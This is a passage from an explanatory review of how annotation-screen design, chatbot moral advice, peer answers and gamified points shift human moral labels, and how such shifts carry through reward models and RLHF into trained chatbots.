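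Schroeder and colleagues can't tell how many of the added labels were mistakes. Annotators had 20 labels to remember, so those working without suggestions may have overlooked some that applied, while suggestions may have reminded the others. An experiment that included deliberately wrong suggestions could distinguish reminders from undue influence. The annotators were also identifying what people were talking about, not judging whether they were right. A label like "recommends deception" seems close to the labels in this experiment, but "acceptable" may not be.

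In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted wrong suggestions in a factual task. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI, each shown next to its source table. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules for which figures counted.

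People didn't accept every suggestion. For one table, 79% rejected a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

One experiment directly tested the effect of effort. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the others did. The researchers warn that this requirement encourages people to accept errors, but it also stopped some from rejecting correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A similar requirement could do more harm on a moral task if raters had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the model.

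People were about as accurate after three wrong suggestions in a row as after three correct ones, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect either. But people with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did, so groups of raters with different attitudes toward AI could produce different labels from the same suggestions.

### Moral advice from a chatbot

A model can also influence raters by giving them its opinion on a moral question. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked people whether it is right to push the stranger in the Push case. Before answering, everyone read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, with or without reasons. The advice originally came from ChatGPT, but some participants were told it came from a human moral advisor.

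| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice in favor | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no reasons | 78% | 19% |

Converted to the scale that Jachimowicz and colleagues used, the gaps for ChatGPT are about 0.9 with reasons and 1.1 without, both larger than the average default effect. Reasons made no significant difference, even when people thought the advisor was human. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that ChatGPT persuaded people with good arguments. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it.

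The gaps may overstate the influence of advice, because the analysis covered only the 1,269 people who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. This probably excluded some people who had paid little attention to the advice. The study also had no group without advice, so it couldn't measure separately how many people each kind of advice moved. Most people in other studies reject pushing, so the advice in favor probably moved more people than the advice against.

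Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured moral judgments before and after conversations with a chatbot. Their 53 participants in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked to the chatbot for five minutes. Four of these conversations were about the act, and the other four were about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. For the conversations about the act, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if below 5.

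When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the other four acts stayed about the same on average. Views on how much punishment people deserved did not change consistently.

The evidence is stronger for an immediate effect than for a lasting one. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Ratings of undiscussed acts that started above 5 also fell significantly by the two-week follow-up. Ratings of discussed acts held steady over the same period, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts narrowed, so part of the two-week change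 would probably have happened without the chatbot.

The neutral conversations also gave people no reason to think about the act for another five minutes, so reflection may explain some of the immediate change. Participants found both kinds of chatbot equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but the evidence is indirect at best.

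### When raters judge a model that has just advised them

Some raters talk to a model before they score it, as PRISM's participants did. If a model's answer persuades a rater that a kind lie is right, the rater may give that answer a high score because it matches their new opinion. Training on such scores would make the model recommend kind lies more often, and the next group of raters would see more of that advice.

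Only parts of this loop have experimental support. Krügel et al. and Teng et al. show that a model's advice can change moral judgments, but neither team asked participants to produce training labels or trained a model on their answers. No one has yet tested whether a rater whose opinion has changed gives the model a higher score, or whether the effect grows over several rounds of training.

Whether the loop would grow depends on how training uses the judgments. Let $m$ be the share of conversations in which a model recommends pushing the stranger. Using the figures for ChatGPT's advice with reasons, the share of raters who then approve of pushing is:

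$$s = 0.27 + 0.43m$$

If each new model recommended pushing exactly as often as raters had approved of it under the previous model, the first model's influence would fade. If the first model always recommended pushing, approval would be 70%, then 57% with the second model, and would eventually settle at about 47%. Approval would settle at the same level if the first model never recommended pushing.

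But RLHF rewards the answer that scores highest, so the next model might always give the advice that most raters approve of. A model that always recommended pushing would continue to do so because 70% of raters would approve, and one that always advised against it would also continue because it would persuade 73% of them. Whichever advice the first model gave would become permanent, even if nobody had chosen it. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy would slow this down, but it would not correct the advice if the reference copy already gave it.

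Comparing two answers should weaken the loop when they give opposite advice, as in the dementia case, because each pulls the rater toward its own advice. It would help less if both answers recommended the lie, or if the rater had already spent ten minutes discussing the case with the model. A company could test for the effect by asking some raters for their verdict before they see the model's answer and others only afterward.

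## What changes when raters see other people's answers, points or leaderboards?

Other people's answers can sway a rater just as a model's advice can. Suppose the dementia screen adds a line stating that 80% of raters chose B, the gentle truth. A rater who leans toward A might switch because they think the majority may have noticed something they missed, or because they don't want to be the odd one out. Psychologists call the first informational conformity and the second normative conformity. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, trace the distinction to a 1955 paper by Deutsch and Gerard. Being watched can also change an answer, even if the rater never sees what others chose. A rater who expects a supervisor to read their answers may pick the ones that make them look good.

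When raters learn something from other raters, their labels still reflect what they believe but no longer count as independent opinions. Raters may also give labels they don't believe because they want to fit in or look good.

### One fake vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested whether visible scores change later votes on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers gave some comments a fake up-vote or down-vote as soon as they appeared. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Observatório da Imprensa reports 4,049 fake up-votes and 1,942 fake down-votes.

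The first person to read a comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it if it had a fake up-vote. If five readers in 100 would normally up-vote a comment, a 32% increase means that between six and seven would. The early advantage grew as more people voted, and comments with a fake up-vote ended up with scores 25% higher than comments the researchers left alone. Readers were no more likely than usual to down-vote the comments with fake up-votes. Fake down-votes prompted readers to correct the score by up-voting.

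The researchers chose the comments at random, so better writing can't explain the higher scores. The experiment doesn't show why people followed the fake up-votes, and the asymmetry may not carry over to moral labels. Users of this site up-voted more than they down-voted, so a down-vote may have looked unfair in a way that a "harmful" label would not.

### Majorities in moral dilemmas

In 2017, Kelly and colleagues tested whether seeing only a count of other people's answers could shift moral judgments. Nearly 600 people read about either a family that eats its dead pet dog or passengers on a sinking lifeboat who sacrifice an injured man, and rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Some first read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had found the act condemnable, and others read that the same number had found it acceptable. Both statements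 were true because the researchers took the numbers from an earlier survey and left out how many people disagreed.

The average rating for eating the dog was 7.1 after the "condemnable" count and 5.8 after the "acceptable" one. For the lifeboat, the averages were 6.1 and 4.8. These differences are $d$ = 0.39 and 0.42, a little below the uncorrected average for framing effects on moral judgments. Neither count produced ratings significantly different from those of people who saw no count, so the experiment gives clearer evidence of a difference between the two counts than of the effect of each one alone.

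Other experiments suggest that a majority's influence depends on which answer it favors. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, gave people trolley-type dilemmas and invented statistics about earlier participants' choices. People conformed strongly to a majority that refused to cause harm (a deontological answer) but hardly at all to one that accepted harm for a better outcome (a consequentialist answer). Bostyn and Roets suggest that people are reluctant to appear willing to sacrifice a life for a good result.

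*An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity* (Fedorov, 2024) found the opposite in Russia. In two experiments, with 72 and 130 participants, people read that 75–85% of others had given a particular answer to each of 12 dilemmas. When the majority was consequentialist, participants gave about one more consequentialist answer out of 12. A deontological majority had no detectable effect, but most participants already favored the deontological answer, which left less room for an increase.

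In Fedorov's next experiment, with 143 people, the displayed majority always opposed the answer that most people had given without pressure. This time both kinds of majority shifted answers, with significant changes on 11 of 18 dilemmas. The method may slightly exaggerate the effect, because Fedorov chose the direction of pressure from the first 50 control participants' answers. On a closely divided dilemma, an answer that was popular by chance in that group would tend to be less popular in the next one. Still, the results suggest that the asymmetry depends on which answer people favor to begin with. This means a company could distort its raters' judgments most by showing them a majority that contradicts what they would have chosen alone.

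The influence can be stronger in a live group. In 2013, Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins asked people to judge moral dilemmas either alone or after hearing the answers of actors posing as participants, and found that the actors changed people's views of what was permissible. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn ran a similar experiment on Zoom in *Online Moral Conformity* (2024). Their 120 participants judged eight dilemmas either alone or after four actors, who usually gave the less popular answer. The actors had a significant effect on judgments in four of the dilemmas. Nobody who answered alone approved of killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% did after hearing the actors approve.

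Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Chiara Lisciandra and colleagues that more closely resembles a labeling screen. People conformed when they heard the others' answers and replied aloud, but not when they read the answers and responded on a computer. Kelly and colleagues and Fedorov did find effects with written statistics, so text on a screen can influence answers too. But a result from a room full of actors probably overstates the effect of a small percentage beside a button.

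### Do people change their minds or just their answers?

Bocian and colleagues had 103 participants judge at home whether various people had good or bad moral character. Up to two weeks later, each participant judged the same people again in front of three actors, who always disagreed with the participant's earlier answer. Participants changed their judgments 43% of the time. In a second study, which used virtual reality, participants did so 28% of the time, whether they thought humans or AI controlled the other characters.

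Some of those changes would have happened without a group. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer to a hard pair about one time in eight. At that rate, a person's answers on two occasions could differ up to 23% of the time. That is well below 43% but close to 28%, although many of the character judgments may have been easier than the kidney choices and so less likely to change.

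Changing an answer in front of a group also doesn't show whether the person learned anything. Kelly and colleagues favor the informational explanation for their results, because participants were anonymous and nobody could reward or punish them for their answers. Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020), in *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons*, likewise conclude that many people conform because they want to get the answer right, but argue that conformity still makes moral judgments unreliable. A majority is useful evidence only if its members had some independent way of finding the right answer, and a rater who sees "80% chose B" can't tell how many of those people were also following a percentage.

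Bostyn and Roets proposed that people fear how a consequentialist answer looks, but they didn't make the comparison this explanation requires. In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz point out that Bostyn and Roets measured judgments only after people had seen the majority's answer. Recording each person's answer beforehand would show who changed it, and asking again later in private would show whether the change lasted.

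### An audience changes the public answer

Rom and Conway (2018) studied how people adjust their answers to make a good impression in *The strategic moral self*. People tend to see someone who refuses to cause harm as warmer, and someone who accepts harm for a better outcome as more competent. Rom and Conway found that people partly anticipate these judgments, especially that accepting harm will make them seem less warm.

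*Impression Formation and Impression Management*, Rom's dissertation, reports an experiment in which 200 Americans imagined an interview for a prestigious scholarship. Half read that the foundation wanted someone skilled, ambitious and good at thinking, and half that it wanted someone good-natured, helpful and good at listening. They then rated how appropriate it was to cause harm for a greater benefit, on a scale from 1 to 7. In front of the interviewers, people would have given an average rating of 5.4 if the foundation valued competence and 4.4 if it valued warmth. Their private ratings barely differed, averaging 5.2 and 5.3.

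Most of the distortion occurred when the foundation valued warmth. People then understated their approval of harm by almost a point. But the audience was imaginary, and the same people gave both private and public ratings, which may have encouraged them to make the two differ.

Describing a task differently may have a similar effect. In another of the experiments, 120 Germans judged dilemmas in a study described as a test of either logical reasoning or emotional competency. The "logical" group rated harm as more acceptable, averaging 4.7 against 4.1. (The dissertation reports this as $d = 1.70$, but the averages and standard deviations give about 0.46.) The description could have made people think more about logic or emotion, rather than made them want to impress anyone. Either way, a company that tells raters it wants a "warm and caring" assistant may change their moral answers, even if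 it doesn't mention morality.

An audience can also improve judgment. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know, but tend to adopt that person's views when they know them. Auditing raters may therefore do less harm if the raters don't know the auditor's opinion of the dementia case.

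### Moral verdicts from Reddit and public consultations

Most paid raters work alone, but some moral training data comes from people who could see one another's answers. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In 2021, Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi published Scruples, a dataset for training and testing models on moral judgment. It contains 32,000 of these stories and 625,000 verdicts from the comments.

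A screenshot in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) shows the score and rank that Reddit visitors see for each post. The order of the comments can depend on their points, so someone may read the most popular ones before giving a verdict. Moderators can hide comment scores for a while and shuffle the comments, so how much earlier votes affect verdicts may vary between forums and over the life of a post.

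The fake-vote experiment suggests that an early up-vote could lift one verdict above equally good ones. It doesn't show that later commenters would then agree with that verdict, since the researchers measured votes and not what people wrote. If they did agree, a large number of comments would give false reassurance. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent verdicts that $n$ related ones are worth:

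$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two commenters' errors on the same post, which is 0 if they judge independently. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 comments would be worth about 17 independent ones. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation that visible votes produce on this forum. Keeping only posts on which nearly all commenters agree wouldn't solve the problem, because they may agree either because the case is obvious or because they followed an early verdict.

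Public consultations can avoid much of this. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a website called Polis to have about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a chatbot. Polis shows participants one statement at a time, which they can agree with, disagree with or pass on. Before voting, they don't see how many others agreed, and they can't reply to statements. However, organizers can display a map of the opinion groups that form as people vote, which shows participants where they stand among them. Polis also uses earlier votes to help decide which statements to show next, so other participants can influence what a person considers even when the map is off.

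### Reasons instead of counts

Hiding other raters' views also hides their arguments. A rater who has never cared for someone with dementia might not know that a man with the condition can grieve afresh each time he is told his wife has died. Another rater could explain this, and if the first rater changed their mind as a result, that would be an improvement. Seeing only the percentage of raters who chose each answer wouldn't teach them this.

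Kelly and colleagues compared two kinds of argument in a second experiment with about 1,000 people. Each message again gave the number of earlier participants who had condemned or accepted the act, this time with a comment from one of them. Some comments appealed to a principle, such as never taking a life, and others expressed outrage or another emotion. The table shows how far ratings on the 11-point scale moved toward the opinion in the message. The first row comes from the experiment that used counts alone.

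| Message | Eating the dog | Lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| Count only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Count and a reasoned comment | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Count and an emotional comment | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Reasoned comments moved people significantly more than emotional ones. The comparison with counts alone is less certain because it involves different groups of people and slightly different numbers. Every message in the second experiment also contained a count, so the effect of an argument by itself is unknown. A separate group of readers rated the "reasoned" comments as only slightly more rational than emotional, 4.7 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Arguments can also move people without being sound, as the experiments with ChatGPT's moral advice suggest.

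People can agree on a verdict in a discussion without being persuaded of it. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) summarizes an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami in which groups discussed moral dilemmas and agreed on a verdict. The groups' verdicts were more utilitarian than the ones people gave individually, but the discussion didn't change the members' own judgments. A company that stored only the group's verdict would record a position that many members didn't hold. If it wants raters to deliberate, it can let them read one another's reasons without names or vote counts, then record each person's final answer in private.

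### Points, levels and leaderboards

Some projects make labeling feel like a game. The Moral Machine presented its dilemmas as cartoons. At the end of a session, it showed players which character they had saved most often and how their choices compared with other people's. It gave no points for a right answer, but anyone who played again had already seen the comparison.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected training data for an open chatbot in 2023, gave volunteers points for writing messages, labeling them and ranking the chatbot answers that other volunteers had written. A public leaderboard showed the highest scorers. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes a similar system for collecting training data in many languages, with points, leaderboards and recognition on social media. Contributors who reached certain goals won certificates and project clothing.

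Designers add these features mainly to attract volunteers and keep them working. *The KIT Motion-Language Dataset* (2016) reports on a project in which volunteers described recordings of human movement. The team added levels after early users wanted to know how much they had done. The team believed the levels helped keep people going, but based this on conversations and their own experience, not an experiment. In a 2017 review, Florian Keusch and Chan Zhang found that game elements tended to make surveys more enjoyable, but had less consistent effects on whether people finished them and on the answers they gave.

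More participation can change the labels even if no individual changes an answer. A leaderboard may appeal to competitive people with a lot of free time, and a few of them could supply a large share of the data. Points for each completed item also reward speed. In the dementia case, a rater who gets the same credit for ten seconds of thought as for two minutes has a reason to click whichever answer looks better at first glance.

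According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), the most basic game element in crowdsourcing is a score that depends on the quality of a worker's response. Such a score makes sense when someone can check the response, but for a contested moral question, "quality" usually has to mean agreement with other raters or with the company.

*Evorus* (2018) describes a chat assistant that used this kind of incentive. Crowd workers proposed replies and voted on them, and the votes became labels for training a system to judge replies automatically. Workers earned points for their own actions and for agreeing with the group's decision to accept a message. A box on the screen showed their current score, which the project later converted into bonus pay.

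Suppose a rater prefers B in the dementia case but thinks there is an 80% chance that most raters will choose A. If matching the majority earns ten points, voting for A earns eight points on average and voting for B earns two. The rater has this incentive even without seeing anyone else's answer. If many raters reason this way, the labels will reflect what raters expect others to think, and most labels could favor A even if most raters prefer B.

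The ESP Game, which collected labels for images in the 2000s, shows how points for agreement can affect what people write. Two players who couldn't communicate saw the same image and earned points when they typed the same word. Ingmar Weber, Stephen Robertson and Milan Vojnović built a program that played without looking at the image, using only the labels already attached to it. The program agreed with its human partner on 69% of images. Players had learned to type obvious words, which were often correct but added little information.

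Rewards linked to other people's answers can also improve accuracy. In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested many financial and social incentives on online workers who answered questions about the content of a website. Workers were most accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and their pay depended on it. But these questions had correct answers, so careful workers could expect to agree. On moral questions, such as whether a kind lie is wrong, careful raters can disagree, and the incentive would penalize whoever holds the less common view.

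### An experiment that would separate the influences

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns raters to moral labeling with and without points or a leaderboard, so the effects on moral content are an inference from other tasks. A good test would also include visible answers and an audience, because a leaderboard that rewards agreement can combine all of these pressures. Raters could judge the same cases in one of several versions:

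| Version of the screen | Compare with | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answer, no extra information | | |
| Count favoring A or B, assigned at random | Anonymous answer | Influence of other people's verdicts |
| Other raters' reasons, without a count | Anonymous answer | Influence of arguments |
| Notice that a supervisor will read the answer | Anonymous answer | Effect of being watched |
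| Points for each completed case | Anonymous answer | Effect of rewarding quantity |
| Points for matching the majority | Points for each completed case | Pressure to predict other raters |
| Public leaderboard based on completed cases | Points for each completed case | Effect of public rank |

Everyone would judge some cases before seeing their version of the screen, and judge them again a week later in private, without points. If their answers returned to the original judgments, that would suggest that people had only gone along with the group or tried to impress someone. If the answers stayed changed, that would suggest that people had learned something or been persuaded, although the researchers would need the anonymous group to show how many would have changed anyway. The researchers should also count how many people quit each version. If the leaderboard drove away the raters who took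 longest over the dementia case, researchers who compared only those who finished would mistake the loss of those raters for a change in people's views.

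## How much of an interface effect reaches the trained model?

If a line of text on the dementia screen moves some raters from the kind lie to the gentle truth, the stored labels change. Training can then cancel, preserve or enlarge that change. The Bradley–Terry formula helps predict which will happen.

### An extra term in the formula

Suppose the company adds a reminder at the top of the screen that users trust the assistant to be truthful, and raters who read it give honesty more weight. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the scores that describe raters' choices on the same screen without the reminder. With it, the chance that a rater picks A becomes:

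$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(u_A - u_B + b(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the feature that the reminder draws raters' attention to, which is recommending a falsehood. Answer A recommends one and B doesn't, so $x_A = 1$ and $x_B = 0$. The number $b$ is how strongly the reminder pushes raters toward answers with that feature. It is negative here because the reminder pushes them away.

If the original scores differ by 0.4 in A's favor, 60% of raters choose A. Adding $b = -0.9$ changes the difference to −0.5 and lowers A's share to 38%.

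Regrouping the terms shows why training doesn't remove the effect:

$$u_A - u_B + b(x_A - x_B) = (u_A + b x_A) - (u_B + b x_B)$$

Each answer's score is now $u + bx$, and the new scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula as well as the old ones did. A developer who checks how well the reward model predicts new choices made on the same screen will therefore find nothing wrong. Hiring more raters brings the estimated gap closer to −0.5, not to 0.4. The estimate would typically differ from −0.5 by about 0.2 with 100 raters and by about 0.02 with 10,000.

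The effect may also spread to other cases. A reward model that learns to deduct 0.9 for recommending a falsehood may deduct the same amount from an answer that helps someone keep a surprise party secret.

The effect is smaller if only some of the labels come from this screen. If only a tenth of the raters saw the reminder, the fitted gap would be about 0.31 instead of 0.4. A company could measure $b$ by showing the reminder to a random half of its raters. Shares of 60% and 38% would imply a difference of 0.9 between the screens, but the company still wouldn't know which screen gives the better answer.

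### Effects that shrink or cancel

A bias toward one side of the screen does much less harm. Suppose that being on the left adds 0.5 to an answer's score and being on the right adds nothing. If A is on the left half the time, its share of the choices is the average of the two cases:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(0.4 + 0.5) + \sigma(0.4 - 0.5)\big] \approx 0.59$$

Without the bias, A's share would be 60%. The bias shrinks the fitted gap from 0.40 to 0.38. Even a side bias of 2 would leave A ahead with 54%.

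In this example, the side bias does less damage than the reminder's effect, partly because it is smaller but mainly because randomizing the sides breaks any link between an answer's position and its text. A reward model can learn to penalize recommending a falsehood, because that is a property of the text. If the company always put the longer answer on the left, the reward model could also learn the side bias, as a preference for length. Similarly, a preselected answer is fairly harmless if the software picks it at random, but not if it always preselects the answer that the current model favors.

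Some interfaces shift every answer by the same amount, perhaps because tired raters find everything a little less harmful. The shift cancels when the reward model learns from comparisons, since adding $c$ to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. But it doesn't cancel for a classifier that learns to label single answers as harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid y) = \sigma(h_y + c)$$

Here $h_y$ is how harmful answer $y$ seems without the shift. With $c = -0.5$, only 38% of raters call an answer harmful if half would have done so without the shift. If the company blocks whatever the classifier scores above 50%, answers that would have scored between 50% and 62% now get through. The classifiers trained on five layouts of the tweet task mostly fit this pattern, since the layouts changed the share of tweets given a label more than which tweets looked worst.

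The shift cancels only if it applies to both answers in a comparison. A company that turns ratings into comparisons could pair an answer rated on last year's form with one rated on this year's. The difference between the forms would then count for or against the newer answer, and newer answers usually come from newer models.

### From scores to answers

The last stage of RLHF can enlarge an effect that the reward model has learned. If that stage ran to completion, the model would give each answer with a probability proportional to:

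$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula leaves out the prompt for simplicity. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, so a smaller $\beta$ makes differences in reward affect the trained model more. If the reference copy gives the two dementia answers equally often, the trained model's chance of giving A instead of B is $\sigma\big((r_A - r_B)/\beta\big)$.

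| Size of $\beta$ | Share of A without the reminder | Share of A with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the model's answers split in the same proportions as the raters' judgments. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reminder that changed the minds of about a fifth of raters reverses the answer almost every user gets.

Training usually stops before it reaches this ideal, and if the reference copy almost never recommends lying, the trained model may rarely do so either. The learned reward is also only an estimate. But the table shows why a small shift in labels doesn't guarantee a small shift in behavior.

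### Would raters notice a wrong label?

Some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as a misclick or a software bug that reverses the recorded label. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice such an error and how many errors it takes to damage a reward model.

The first test was for choice blindness, the tendency to defend a choice one never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened.

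Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate when shown it.

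Participants who missed a swap didn't necessarily adopt the other view. In 69 cases their reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, in 42 they matched the answer swapped in, and in 71 they were too vague to match either. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer wasn't the one they had picked, and some people may have noticed but not wanted to argue with the software. Nine of the people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterward.

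Wu replies that raters' unspoken doubts don't help a company, because they are never recorded. That is right if the recorded choice is already wrong. But in ordinary labeling the company stores the first click, and this experiment gives no reason to think the first clicks were wrong. The experiment is more relevant to quality checks. A company that asks raters to confirm or explain their earlier choices shouldn't expect them to catch most errors.

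The answers covered general topics, and people may hold their moral views more firmly. Wu cites a 2012 study by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg in which researchers reversed some of people's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. Raters judging a chatbot's advice to a stranger might notice fewer, since they have less at stake. The page also showed only one answer, whereas professional labeling tools often show both.

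### How many wrong labels does it take?

Random errors have a predictable effect on the Bradley–Terry model. If a share $s$ of the labels is reversed at random, A's share changes from $P$ to $P'$:

$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2s)\big(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Random label errors move the result toward 50% but not past it, unless more than half of the labels are wrong. In the dementia example, reversing 22% of the labels at random would cut A's share from 60% to 56%. The honesty reminder also changed at least 22 clicks in 100, but mostly in one direction, so A's share fell to 38% and B won.

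To test the effect of random errors, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset after reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu used two types of model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured each model's reward margin on comparisons it hadn't seen in training. The reward margin is how much higher, on average, a model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one.

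The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong in the small model's training data and 32.6% in the larger model's. For close pairs, the formula predicts a halving at 25%, which is between these two figures. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher, barely changed. The small model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

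Wu treats this as a hidden failure, because a company that tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice the damage. But a smaller margin is partly harmless. If every gap between scores shrinks by half, the effect on the last stage of training is the same as doubling $\beta$, and the developer can offset that by halving $\beta$. The order of the scores matters more, and according to the formula, random errors should mostly not change it.

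With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's preferred answer differed from the clean model's on 11.3% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on clean labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the errors didn't cause all of these changes. Still, many verdicts can change while accuracy stays nearly the same, and a company that cares about moral questions would want to know which ones changed.

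A reward model that learns little from its labels may also rely on superficial features. The clean model's scores rose slightly with answer length (correlation 0.16). When half the training labels were wrong, so that the labels contained no information, the small model ranked answers partly by length (rank correlation 0.39).

Wu also reversed labels selected by margin size. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The small model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

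This is the most worrying result for moral judgments, because wording and other features of a screen probably change the most labels in close cases. It is also surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair should change a reward model's scores more than a wrong label on a close one. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't establish why those pairs mattered so much. It also reversed the label on every close pair, which is far more than a badly designed screen would do.

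Finally, Wu checked whether the damaged reward models would choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model graded the picks. The clean model's picks averaged 0.335 higher than a random answer, while those of the model trained with half its labels reversed showed no improvement. The clean model had an advantage because it also did the grading.

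Wu adds that even the useless reward model scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew, which made the selection look successful. This would happen with any scorer, because the best of 64 scores can't be lower than the best of the first 32. It is still a good reason not to judge a model by the reward it was trained to maximize.

None of these tests used an actual interface change, and Wu didn't train a chatbot with RLHF on the reversed labels. The experiments show how much random or targeted label corruption two reward models can tolerate, but an interface that favors one value would produce errors that are neither random nor targeted in this way.

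### The same ratings, processed differently

So far, direct evidence that task design can change a trained model has come mainly from the five tweet layouts, the comparison of factual labels with rule verdicts, and the hindsight experiments, which used AI evaluators. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on human ratings instead.

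In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers that a model without safety training had given to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. Participants used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, and each answer had about three raters on average.

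The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune seven small or medium-sized models, mostly with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of their outputs from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each version of the data reduced toxicity, averaged across the seven models.

| Version of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five points | −0.242 |
| Every rating, merged into three points | −0.225 |
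| Every rating except "neutral", merged into two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point data reduced toxicity 22% more than training on two-point data, and they conclude that finer scales train better models. But every participant used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the answers afterward to create the two-point data, as Park and colleagues did with their graded moral labels. So the experiment doesn't test how raters would have answered if they had been given fewer options. In the extended version of the paper (2025), the researchers recommend that future studies collect ratings on each scale directly.

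The three-point result is less certain. Ali and colleagues report almost the same p-value (0.014) for the gap between five and three points as for the gap between five and two, although the first gap is less than half the size of the second. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

The lower half of the table compares ways of handling disagreement between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers to vote on. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so the version that kept only unanimous answers probably had about 260.

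The average and the majority vote are easier to compare because both gave each answer one label, and the average did clearly better. With about three raters per answer, votes must often have tied, and the researchers broke ties at random, which may be why the majority vote did hardly better than a single rater. A company that can afford only three raters per answer should probably average their ratings or keep them all.

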